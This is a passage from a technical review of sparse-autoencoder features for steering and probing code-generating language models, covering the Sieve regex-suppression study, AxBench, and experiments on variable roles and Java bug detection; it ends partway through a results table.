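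Tahimic and Cheng could separate the two explanations using the outputs they already have. They could count how many of the edited model's outputs contain a complete function, and compare the pass rate among those outputs with the original pass rate. They could also check the 272 tasks that the model failed before the edit. If these outputs turned into comments as well, the direction supports code in general, whether correct or incorrect. A better control would be another layer-16 feature that promotes whitespace but is unrelated to the test results.

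When Ferrando and colleagues removed the direction for unrecognized names, the chat model declined far fewer questions about those names. This effect was narrower, which makes it better evidence that the direction has a specific function.

If the *incorrect* feature caused errors, removing its direction should have repaired programs. Removing it fixed 6 programs, or 2.2% of the failures, while removing the control direction fixed 15.

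### Attention to test cases

Tahimic and Cheng also measured which parts of the prompt the model attends to. At the last prompt token, they summed the attention weights of all heads in the steered layer over each of three parts of the prompt: the task description, the test cases and the line `# Solution:`. They expressed each sum as a percentage of the total and compared steered with unsteered runs.

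Steering with the correct feature raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.60 percentage points. Steering with the incorrect feature lowered it by 12.69 points and raised the share on `# Solution:` by 17.54 points. The share on the description fell in both cases, by no more than 8 points. The paper concludes from this that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests, and that prompts should favor test examples over detailed descriptions.

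The steering results don't support that conclusion. The intervention increased attention to the tests by 14.60 points, but six fewer programs passed. If attention to the tests made programs succeed, the pass rate should have gone up. Comparing the change in attention for the 11 repaired programs with that for the 17 broken ones would be a more direct check. The fall under the incorrect feature is even harder to interpret, because steering that strongly reduces the output to repeated 8s.

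Lieberum and colleagues' residual stream SAEs take their input at the end of a layer, after that layer's attention has run, so adding a direction there can't affect attention in the same layer. Tahimic and Cheng presumably added it before the layer ran, but they don't describe this step. Ferrando and colleagues instead measured attention in later layers, in heads already known to retrieve facts about a name, and repeated the measurement with random directions.

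The advice about prompts can be tested without looking inside a model. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, wrote 20 kinds of deliberately vague task, each with two valid readings, and made six versions of each. For example, "Remove duplicates from a list" could mean keeping the items in order of first appearance (rule A) or sorting the result (rule B). The model saw the same description and the same three test inputs for both rules, and only the expected outputs differed. A switch counted only if, on new inputs, the program written from the A tests followed rule A and the program written from the B tests followed rule B.

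| Model | Follows B when told in words | Follows B when shown tests | Switches correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 65.0% | 21.1% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 43.3% | 31.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 100% | 66.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 100% | 70.3% | 65.8% |

Every model followed rule B more often when the description stated it than when three tests implied it. The models tended to follow their default rule, which was usually A. Qwen2.5-Coder still followed rule A in 65% of the cases where the tests required B. This suggests that one clear sentence works better than three examples for a developer who needs a particular behavior, contrary to Tahimic and Cheng's advice. Gemma 2 2B wasn't tested, but it is smaller than all five models that were, and the smaller ones were the worst at following tests.

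Tests are still worth including in the prompt. On MBPP+, adding inputs with their correct outputs to the description raised the pass rate of all five models by 7 to 10 points. Inputs alone helped less, and the outputs accounted for 3.5 to 7.5 points of the gain. Liang and colleagues kept the function's name and arguments in every version of the prompt and scored the programs on inputs the model had not seen, so the gain doesn't come from learning the name or copying the answers. Incorrect outputs lowered the larger models' scores considerably. Qwen3.8 scored 79.5% with correct outputs and 47.4% with incorrect ones.

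The benefit depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, only Qwen3.8 clearly gained from the correct outputs, and on LiveCodeBench none of the models did. Tahimic and Cheng used only MBPP, where each description is a single sentence and examples therefore add more than they would to a long specification.

Liang and colleagues also measured how far different prompts moved the model's activations at the last prompt token, compared with the description alone. In an earlier MBPP+ experiment, adding three tests moved them by an average cosine distance of 0.029. Using only the tests moved them further, by 0.043, but the model solved fewer tasks.

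## Suppressing regular expressions in generated code

*Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, December 2024) is a case study from Tilde Research, an AI research company, subtitled "SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task". The task, which came from a company's everyday work, was to stop a model from using regular expressions in the tests it wrote. This was a much narrower aim than steering Gemma 2 toward "correct code", which broke more programs than it fixed.

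### The problem at Benchify

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes text. For example, `\d{4}` matches four digits in a row. Benchify, a startup, used a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check that the outputs have some required property. Benchify found that the model was much more likely to write a test without false positives, where correct code is flagged as wrong, when it used ordinary string methods instead of regexes, even though the string-method tests sometimes covered less.

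For example, suppose a function turns titles into web addresses, so that "Top 10 Films" becomes `top-10-films`. A simple test checks that the result has no spaces or capital letters. A test that uses a regular expression might require the result to match `^[a-z]+(-[a-z]+)*$`, which allows only lowercase words joined by hyphens. That pattern leaves out digits, so the test rejects `top-10-films` even though it is correct.

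Benchify had already tried to stop the model from using regexes by improving the prompt and by asking a second model to rewrite the answers, but it discarded both approaches, according to the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, who discussed Sieve in a public thread. The task's instructions were long, and the model followed them well enough except for the rule about regexes. Marks said that changing the prompt to fix this made the model fail to follow other instructions.

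### Finding a regex feature

Karvonen and colleagues used SAE features both to detect regexes and to steer the model away from generating them. The main alternative was a supervised direction, which researchers get by training a probe on examples with and without regexes.

Examples that isolate regexes are hard to collect because code with regexes also tends to process text, import Python's `re` module and contain a lot of backslashes. A probe trained on a carelessly built dataset might learn to detect any of these instead of the regexes themselves. An SAE learns its features without labels, so a researcher needs examples only to choose among the features it has already learned.

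Tilde Research trained its own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the residual stream at layers 8, 10 and 12. The training data was a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, from a Stack Overflow dataset and a set of tested Python exercises. Training took little compute, around nine hours on A100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The focus on code avoids a weakness of the Gemma Scope and Qwen3 SAEs, whose training text was not mainly code, but Tilde Research does not recommend its SAEs for general use because the data was so specialized.

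The SAEs are TopK, with k set to 64 or 512, so a regex feature can be left inactive when other features are stronger. As in the spelling experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the larger k should mean fewer missed regexes but more false alarms.

### Conditional steering

The intervention ran at every token but did nothing unless the feature was active. If f is the feature's activation, d its direction and c the value to which the researcher wants to set it, the edit is

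x_new = x + (c − f)d if f > 0, and x_new = x otherwise.

Setting c to zero has an effect only when the feature is active, because an inactive feature is already at zero. Clamping a feature to a negative value is conditional in this way only if the software first checks that the feature is active.

The constant steering in the Gemma 2 experiments added the same vector to every activation. A third option is to subtract the activation's component along d, whether or not the feature is active. To illustrate the difference, suppose the regex feature is the first feature in the invented dictionary from earlier, with direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 2.

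| Edit | Token with the feature active, (3, 1) | Token with the feature inactive, (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering, α = −3 | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Subtract the component along d | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Clamp the feature to zero | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

All three methods have the same effect on tokens where the feature is active. Only clamping does not change tokens where the feature is inactive, which are most of the tokens in a typical program.

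This probably explains much of Sieve's success in avoiding side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, without such a condition, amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for harmless inputs. One participant in the thread about Sieve pointed out that a prompt has a similar disadvantage because it is present on every input.

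A conditional edit depends on how accurately its feature detects regular expressions. The edit disturbs code that was fine if the feature is active on ordinary string handling, and it leaves in place any regex the feature misses. Absorption could cause such misses, for instance if a separate feature for `re.compile` activates instead of the general one. Still, recognizing a regex in code is far easier than predicting test results before any code exists, which Tahimic and Cheng's failure feature had to do.

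### Did it beat the baselines?

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAE features with supervised directions for both detection and steering, and the SAE features performed better. Marks was not surprised that SAEs might win where good labelled data is scarce, but thought such data for regexes was more "tricky and annoying" to produce than fundamentally out of reach. Marks put the chance that the team had been unlucky with their dataset at about 30%, and wanted independent checks of the claims that simple prompt changes don't solve the problem and that a better dataset wouldn't let probes win.

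The finding that SAE steering had fewer side effects than prompting surprised Marks more. Marks guessed that this advantage would disappear as models got better at following long lists of instructions. Llama 3.1 8B was already a small model in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about whether a current frontier model would need steering.

Counting regexes isn't enough to judge the method, since a model can avoid them by writing useless tests. Scoring is also less straightforward than on HumanEval, where trusted tests check an unknown program. Here the generated code is itself a test, so it must be run on a program known to be correct, where any failure is a false positive. A test that checks nothing will never fail, so scoring also requires programs with known bugs that a good test should catch. Benchify cared most about reducing false positives, for which regexes were only a proxy, and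 was willing to give up some coverage to avoid them.

### Detecting a regex and trying again

The strongest objection in the thread was that finding a regex doesn't require an SAE. A few lines of ordinary code can search the output for one, and the model can then regenerate that part, a method called rejection sampling.

The authors replied that it was a strong baseline they hadn't considered, and that they suspected it would do well. But they said that by the time a model writes a line with a regex, its earlier code has often committed it to that approach, for example by leaving out an import or variable that another solution would need. The software would therefore have to regenerate whole blocks instead of single lines.

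The number of attempts needed to regenerate an answer until it follows the rule depends on how often the model breaks it. If the model uses a regex in 10% of its answers, it needs 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 attempts on average, and lowering the rate to 1% saves only about 0.1 attempts. One participant calculated that with 20 independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, the average rises to 1/0.9²⁰ ≈ 8.2 attempts, compared with 1.2 if steering lowers each rate to 1%. But Benchify had trouble with only one rule, so regeneration would take many attempts only if the model used regexes in most of its answers. Another participant suggested that it might have.

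Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, proposed a variation in which the software would check the output about every hundred tokens. If it found a regex, it would go back, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and continue from there. Dhruv Pai, a Sieve co-author, called this a reasonable baseline but said that resampling takes a lot of compute and that it is hard to insert the comment in a useful way. Pai added that repeating the instruction just before generation hadn't helped, but called this very circumstantial evidence. It is weak evidence against Conmy's idea because a reminder at the start doesn't remove a regex the model has already begun to write. Someone else noted that resampling should take little extra compute if the software keeps its stored computations for the earlier tokens.

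Benchify did not deploy the method because, the researchers said, it was giving priority to other parts of its product. They left the work as a case study. Their demonstration ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is convenient for research but slower than the software that companies normally use to serve models. Afterwards they looked for tasks where success can't be judged by matching strings, since steering is more likely to be worth the effort there.

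*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for claims that SAE features can control a task. A few selected successes are weak evidence. Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities, is moderate evidence. Strong evidence also needs matched baselines and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence. The evidence from Sieve is roughly moderate. It used a real task and a serious supervised competitor, but lacked the simple baseline that its developers expected to perform well.

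### AxBench

In January 2025, a month after Sieve came out, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, a much broader test of steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is nearly the opposite of Sieve's.

In the steering part, a method must get the model to include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the final score 0, so an answer that only repeats the word "baseball" scores 0 even though it includes the concept.

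Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also lagged in the other part of the benchmark, detecting whether a text contains a concept. Difference-in-means was among the best detection methods. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

The steering result doesn't contradict Sieve, because the tasks differ. AxBench tests adding a concept everywhere, which is easy to request in a prompt. Sieve suppressed one construct where it occurred, after prompting had failed. The detection result is harder to reconcile with Sieve, because Sieve's edit depends on a detector. However, AxBench had labelled examples for its concepts, and Karvonen and colleagues' argument depends on such examples being hard to get for regexes.

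Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model used in Sieve, answer in a chosen language. Consistent with AxBench, difference-in-means scored 84.5 when computed on the residual stream and 42.3 on SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench, which relied on Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions, used the wrong features or at least mislabeled them. They instead matched features to the tags people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball" on a sports question.

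They counted a feature as predicting the tag for a post if it was active on more than a set share of the post's tokens. They scored the match with a calibrated F1, which replaces the tag's actual base rate with a fixed one, here 0.001. This avoids the problem that made Tahimic and Cheng's F1 scores misleading. At such a low rate, false alarms lower the score sharply, so a feature that flags every baseball post but also 1% of the others scores only 0.17. A conditional edit like Sieve's also needs a feature with few false alarms, because each one changes text that should have been left alone.

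After removing rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair, whereas AxBench used one strength for all features. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with features for several of the eleven forums scored about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting was still better overall, but SAE steering closed most of the gap on the rating for including the concept.

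Part of the improvement seems to come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. The LoRA score, however, was measured on AxBench's own concepts. LoRA might well have improved too if it had been trained on a concept like "baseball", so the claim that SAEs match it is uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen have better evidence that labels matter, because when they steered 100 random features under their Neuronpedia names, the results were about as poor as AxBench had reported.

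Even so, they don't recommend steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" and say it is useful in research for checking that a feature's name matches what the feature does.

### Does a clear meaning make a feature useful?

Karvonen and colleagues chose features whose meaning they could recognize, which leaves open whether such features are also the best for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this question in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

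Each SAE got an interpretability score, based on how well a language model's descriptions of its features predicted their activity on new passages, and a steering score from AxBench. Kendall's τ, the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Assuming no ties, the more interpretable SAE had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

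The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. At about 520, τ was −0.22, but with only 15 SAEs at each level, that is compatible with no relationship. These comparisons are between whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether a feature with a clear meaning steers better than a vague one in the same dictionary, which is what someone choosing a regex feature needs to know.

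Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, and among the selected features the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to about zero. They kept the best-performing group of features for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing the group after seeing its scores.

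Steering scores can also remain low after a large percentage improvement. *From Input to Output* (2026) selects features based on both what activates them and how they affect the output. On 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, this improved steering by 23.2% over using all the features, but the score only rose from 0.140 to about 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2. The older filter, based on output effects alone, did slightly worse than no filter.

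## Features for the roles that variables play

Most of what a programmer understands about code is harder to search for than a regex, including the role a variable plays. `total += price` and `i += 1` use the same operator, but `total` accumulates a sum and `i` counts. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent such differences, whether SAE features preserve them, and whether editing those features changes the code a model writes.

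### Eleven roles

The categories come from research on how people understand programs. In *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables*, the computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi defines a variable's role by the sequence of values it takes and by how those values depend on other variables. The role doesn't depend on what the program uses the variable for, so a counter has the same role whether it indexes an array or only appears in debugging output.

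This short program contains six of the eleven roles:

```
limit = 100
total = 0
cheapest = prices[0]
over = False
for i in range(len(prices)):
    price = prices[i]
    total += price
    if price < cheapest:
        cheapest = price
    if price > limit:
        over = True
```

| Role | What happens to the variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | `limit` |
| Stepper | Goes through a predictable sequence | `i` |
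| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest item | `price` |
| Gatherer | Accumulates the effect of many items | `total` |
| Most-wanted holder | Keeps the best item so far | `cheapest` |
| One-way flag | Changes once and never changes back | `over` |
| Follower | Takes the old value of another variable | `prev` in `prev = cur; cur = read()` |
| Temporary | Holds a value very briefly | `tmp` in `tmp = a; a = b; b = tmp` |
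| Walker | Moves through a data structure | `node` in `node = node.next` |
| Container | Gains and loses elements | `queue` in `queue.append(job)` |
| Organizer | Only reorders its elements | `names` in `names.sort()` |

Sajaniemi originally found the roles by classifying all the variables in three programming textbooks, which doesn't guarantee that programmers think in these terms. In *Roles of Variables in Experts' Programming Knowledge*, Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto (2005) therefore asked professional programmers who had never heard of roles to sort the 30 variables in five short C programs into groups of similar ones. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, the programmers' groups had an average similarity of 0.51 to the roles, 0.19 to a grouping by form of assignment and 0.11 to one by naming style.

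The boundaries between roles are not sharp. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto give the example of a variable that runs through the Fibonacci numbers. A mathematician who knows the sequence may see a stepper, and a beginner may see a gatherer that adds up earlier values.

### Labelling 126,926 files

Vasson and colleagues turned each role into a set of rules that a program can check. The rules use a graph of the code's syntax, order of execution and data flow, which the existing tool Joern extracts from the source. The code doesn't have to run, so the rules also work on single files taken out of their projects.

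For a stepper, the code must repeatedly update the variable from its own previous value by simple arithmetic, using only fixed values or other steppers. For example, `i += stride` qualifies if `stride` never changes. In `total += price`, `total` is a gatherer because the added amount comes from the data. For a most-wanted holder, the code must compare the variable with a candidate and replace its value if the candidate is better. A one-way flag must start as true or false, and no later assignment can restore its initial value once it has changed, as in `found = found or match`.

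The researchers specified these rules, had coding agents implement them, and applied them to public GitHub code in C, C++, JavaScript and Python, plus 53 Ruby files. Of about 3.5 million variables, 1.74 million received at least one role. Fixed values account for 74% of the labels, while the corpus has only 1,499 most-wanted holders and 724 followers.

A human annotator assigned roles to 660 of the variables without seeing the automatic labels. Against the annotator's labels, the rules had a precision of 0.855 and a recall of 0.678. They identified all 19 most-wanted holders but only 14 of the 30 most-recent holders. These figures don't apply to the whole corpus, because the sample deliberately included variables whose names hinted at a role that the rules had not assigned. Vasson and colleagues also have no measure of how often two annotators would agree, which matters for categories with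 unclear boundaries.

Roles that the rules miss affect every later step, because a variable without a label counts as a negative example. If a probe correctly recognizes a most-recent holder that the rules missed, that counts as a false positive.

### Why the labels should come from outside the model

When researchers name a feature after the passages that activate it most, they fit the name to the feature, and they can widen the name if the feature later turns out to fire on something else. *DECODE* (2026) points out that SAE features have no true explanation to check a description against, so the usual scores for descriptions are only substitutes for that check.

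Sajaniemi defined the roles long before anyone trained the models in this study, so a feature can fail to match them. These independent definitions also let researchers construct hard cases, such as a nearly identical program in which the variable no longer has the role.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed that feature names can mislead when they aren't tested against counterexamples. They selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which is how several earlier studies had identified "reasoning features". Then they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that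 activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, so no feature passed all the tests.

Role labels don't remove this danger entirely. Roles are defined by how a variable behaves, but the automatic rules assign them from code patterns, so a probe trained on these labels could learn only the patterns. Vasson and colleagues therefore compared their probes with simple text classifiers and tested the probes on edited programs.

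### What each of the four predictors isolates

The main experiment uses publicly available SAEs at four layers each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The researchers paired every variable that had a given role with one not labeled with that role, in the same language, with the same kind of declaration and in similar surroundings where possible. The test set has 4,238 such pairs.

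In `total += price`, the model processes `total` before the rest of the statement. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted a new mention of the variable, such as `print(total)`, after the statement and read the activation there. They then predicted the variable's role in four ways. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest of the five model averages.

| Predictor | AUROC on matched pairs | Role-removing edits ranked correctly |
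|---|---|---|
| Probe on the residual activation | 0.906–0.913 | 81.3–87.7% |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 73.9–78.4% |
| Probe on 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 72.2–75.3% |
| One SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62.2–71.3% |

The first two probes are the same kind and take input vectors of the same length, so the gap between them, roughly three to five points of AUROC, is the loss from passing the activation through the SAE.

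A probe on 64 features performs almost as well as one on the full reconstruction, so a small part of the dictionary is enough to recover most of the information the reconstruction provides. The features can also provide information that the reconstruction obscures, because overlapping feature directions blur together there, whereas a probe on the features can use each one separately. The small gap could therefore reflect a loss from dropping features that is partly offset by a gain from avoiding the blur.

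By far the largest drop, about ten points or more, comes from cutting down to a single feature. Tahimic and Cheng used this restriction when they searched for a predictor of failed code. Feature splitting is one likely cause of the drop. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, treats a concept as split when adding another feature to a small probe raises its F1 by more than a set amount. Extra features can also help by picking up things that tend to accompany a role, so the gain from using 64 features instead of one doesn't prove that each role is split.

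The best single features look like rather general ones that happen to help predict roles. In layer 9 of Gemma 3 4B, the same feature was the best predictor of two roles, with high activation indicating a most-recent holder and low activation indicating a follower. Its automatic description, "assignment with value", fits both.

The result agrees with AxBench's findings on detection and with other studies outside code that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites.

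The features look weaker when compared with plain text classifiers. One of these classifiers used only short character sequences from the code up to the point where the probe read the activation. For most-wanted holders, it reached an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the residual probe and 0.75 for the single SAE feature. Giving every variable the same score yields 0.50. The residual probe beat the text classifiers on every role in every model, so the activations do contain information beyond these surface patterns, but the results don't show that a single feature does.

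All these results come from one split of the data into training and test sets. The split keeps known copies of the same code in the same set, but it can put files from one repository in both, so a project's coding habits may appear in both sets.

### Edits that remove a role

The two variables in a matched pair often come from different programs and can differ in many ways besides the role. For a closer test, Vasson and colleagues changed a program just enough to remove the role. In a function that times a benchmark over 100 runs, for instance, `total += result` became `total = result`. This makes the variable a most-recent holder, though its name, its starting value of zero and the loop around it all still suggest a sum. Language models checked that the original had the role and the new version didn't, which left 1,698 pairs.

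The residual probe scored the original program higher than the edited one in 81 to 88% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. But at the threshold chosen on validation data, it still classified 68 to 71% of the edited programs as having the role.

The two results are compatible because a probe can score the original above the edited version and still wrongly accept the edited version. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, this happens if the original scores 0.9 and the edited version scores 0.7. The published averages imply that the probes accepted at least 90% of the originals and about 70% of the edited versions, so a probe used to detect gatherers would accept most lookalikes. The researchers had set the threshold using ordinary negatives, which resemble the positives much less than an edited copy does. The probe responds to the behavior that defines the role, but usually too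 weakly to outweigh the other code patterns that accompany that behavior.

Single features did worse still, as three examples from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B illustrate:

| Role | Automatic description of the feature | AUROC, matched pairs | AUROC, edited programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-wanted holder | "highest or lowest extremes" | 0.848 | 0.474 |
| One-way flag | "boolean data types" | 0.949 | 0.354 |
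| Stepper | "loop variables and iterators" | 0.764 | 0.536 |

The feature with an AUROC of 0.949 for one-way flags scored below chance against edited programs. It tended to be more active once the variable had stopped being a one-way flag, so the high AUROC is not enough to call it a one-way flag feature. The description "boolean data types" may be accurate, since a flag that can flip back is still a Boolean and the edit may add another `True` or `False`. The first feature also fires on English text about finding the lowest air fares.

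The SAE's reconstruction lost more here than on the matched pairs. A probe on the reconstruction ranked the edits correctly 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points less often than the residual probe did, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for all five models. The text classifier ranked 75.0% of the edits correctly, about as many as the probes on the reconstruction or on 64 features. The SAEs seem to preserve the usual signs of a role better than the behavior that defines it.

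Ma and colleagues offer a possible reason. In a simplified model, they write an activation as av₁ + bg, where v₁ is a fixed cue that nearly always accompanies a concept and g is the part that varies from one example to the next, spread over many directions. For example, the cue might have strength 3, and the varying part might also have length 3 but be spread evenly over nine perpendicular directions, so that each has strength 1. With an L1 penalty of weight λ = 2 and a dictionary containing exactly these ten directions, the best code reduces every strength by λ/2 = 1. The cue's strength falls to 2 and the other nine fall to zero, so the SAE keeps only the cue even though both parts were equally large.

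Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share recovered from the varying part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they have a similar result for TopK. They present the model as motivation because it leaves out how an SAE is trained. For variable roles, the cue might be a comparison inside a loop, and the varying part might carry what the program then does with the result, but nobody has tested this.

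### Names, languages and position

Variable names often reveal their roles, as with `best`, `count` or `prev`. To test how much the probes depended on names, Vasson and colleagues replaced the variable's name with a neutral one throughout the program, for both members of 100 pairs per role. The AUROC of a classifier given only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492. The residual probe's AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points and stayed at 0.878 or above.

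Other names and comments remained, so the model could still have used a comment such as "find the largest value". Renaming also changed about one in nine individual decisions, so they were less stable than one might infer from the AUROC.

The programming language affected detection more for some roles than for others. For steppers, the residual probe's AUROC was 0.972 in Python and 0.682 in JavaScript. How well single features detected a role depended on how the program implemented it. At the chosen thresholds, they detected 90% of steppers that a `for` loop updates but only 62% of other steppers, as one would expect from features for loop variables.

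The residual probe's accuracy also depended on where it was applied. At the variable's original mention, it ranked 50 to 59% of the role-removing edits correctly in the one layer per model where this was tested. At the end of the statement, without any inserted text, it ranked 79 to 92% correctly. Most of these results therefore concern what a model can infer about code it has already processed. When the model is generating code, the same information may become available too late to guide the statement it is writing.

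Vasson and colleagues also asked the models about variable roles directly, in prompts that included a definition of the role, the code and up to eight solved examples. Gemma 3 12B answered about 66% of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 27B 72%, where guessing would score 50%. In the renaming experiment, the residual probes were right about 83% of the time before the names changed, though on a different set of variables. The models may represent more about roles than they can report. However, the probes had also trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules, and could have learned quirks of those rules.

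### Removing a role from generated code

Vasson and colleagues tested whether these features influence what a model writes by applying the same two interventions as Tahimic and Cheng, steering and direction removal, while the three Gemma models solved MBPP tasks. They improved on the earlier controls by comparing each feature with ten random ones from the same layer. They then used the automatic rules to label the variables in the generated programs.

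The removal tests used tasks where both the reference solution and the model's original program contained the role. Each outcome in the table is the result of testing one feature on one task.

| Model | Role label disappears | Disappears and tests pass | Same, and original also passed | Lead over random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 | 1.4 points |
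| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 | 3.7 points |

The second column alone doesn't show that the features control the roles, because a program loses its gatherer most easily when the whole program breaks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the direction of one most-wanted-holder feature eliminated the role every time, but so did removing one of the random directions. The share of programs that passed their tests fell by 29 percentage points.

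To lose the role and still pass the tests, the model has to solve the task in another way, for example by calling `sum(prices)` instead of adding up the prices in a loop. A low count could just mean that the model can't do this, so the last column matters most. It gives the lead in the rate of role changes with passing tests, and all three confidence intervals include zero. The outcomes come from only 32, 32 and 63 different tasks, so the comparison could have missed a modest real effect, especially in the largest model.

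Some of the failures probably have nothing to do with roles. The models often followed the Python function with a solution in Java, and the tests ran on the complete output. One program in a random sample correctly selects the odd numbers from a list but fails, with or without steering, because of the non-Python code after it. A cutoff rule like the one used for Codex might have let such programs pass. Before any intervention, Gemma 3 4B passed only 14 of the 121 tasks, compared with 33 for the older and smaller Gemma 2 2B. With so few working programs, there were few chances to observe a change that leaves the program working.

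### Adding a role

For steering, the researchers used tasks where the reference solution had the role and the model's own program lacked it. They chose the steering strength that produced the role most often on half of the tasks and measured the effect on the other half. Steering with the representative features in Gemma 2 2B produced the role in at most 19% of cases. Across the three models, steering with the representative features produced programs that had the role and passed their tests 0.9 to 1.9 points more often than steering with random features, and again every interval included zero.

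Steering shifted some of the syntax that goes with a role. Among the 59 pairs in which both versions were valid Python, steering with a stepper feature raised the share of Gemma 2 2B's programs containing a `range` call by 20 percentage points.

Vasson and colleagues then restricted the choice of strength to protect correctness. They scaled the directions to 0, 1, 3 or 10% of the typical length of a residual activation and accepted a strength only if it caused no net loss of passing programs on twelve calibration tasks. The selected strength was zero for ten of eleven combinations of model and role.

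That result is weaker than it sounds because ties went to the smaller strength. Zero was therefore also chosen whenever steering did no harm but produced no additional working program with the role, which is quite likely with so few tasks. In the one remaining combination, most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B, the SAE direction produced the role in four of five eligible test tasks and a probe's direction in three. The SAE direction, the probe's direction and a random direction each produced only one program that had the role and passed the tests.

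In the larger experiment, the strengths recorded for 20 of the 22 features in the two smaller models don't match the values they should have been derived from, and the researchers could not establish why. They treat the recorded strengths as what was actually run and warn against comparing the models with each other. They also can't show that they picked their representative features before seeing the outcomes, so the totals over all features are the safer evidence.

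The individual programs help explain how a program can contain a role and still not work. In one selected success, Gemma 3 4B without steering had answered a task about finding the most frequent item in a list with only `return 0`. Steered with a most-wanted-holder feature, it wrote a search that updates `max_count` and `max_item` whenever an item has a higher count, and the program passed all three tests. In one failure, Gemma 2 2B without steering had correctly checked whether a substring occurs inside any string in a list. Steering with a walker feature added a walker, but the new program tested whether a string was *equal* to the substring and passed only one of three tests.

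Of 292 such outcomes in the two smaller models, eight went from failing to passing, and these came from six combinations of model and task. In two of them, one computing the volume of a cuboid and the other dividing a product by a list's length, the repaired program still lacked the role that the steering was supposed to add.

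## Detecting bugs and vulnerabilities in existing code

A bug fix often changes a few tokens and leaves the rest of the function alone, much like the edits Vasson and colleagues made to remove a variable's role. Researchers can run the versions from before and after a fix through a language model and look for features whose activations differ between them.

Detecting bugs in existing code differs from predicting whether a model's own program will pass its tests. Tahimic and Cheng's features could reflect only the programming task, because the program had not been written yet. When the input is a finished function, the defect is in the text and a feature can respond to it directly, as the Claude feature did to `rihgt`. The labels also come from a different source. A function is labeled buggy because a developer later changed it, and the patched version may still contain other bugs.

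### Java functions before and after a fix

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025), Melo, Mamede and colleagues used GPT-2 Small (OpenAI, 2019) and Gemma 2B (apparently Gemma 2 2B, since its SAEs came from Gemma Scope). They trained only a classifier on top of the existing models and SAEs. Their data came from three collections of single-function Java bugs, with a buggy and a patched version of each function.

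| Dataset | Origin of the bugs | Pairs | Functions in the test set | F1 (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 17 open-source projects | 488 | about 195 | 0.76 (GPT-2 Small) |
| GitHub-Bug Java | 2023 commits in 55 repositories | 90 | 36 | 0.89 (Gemma) |
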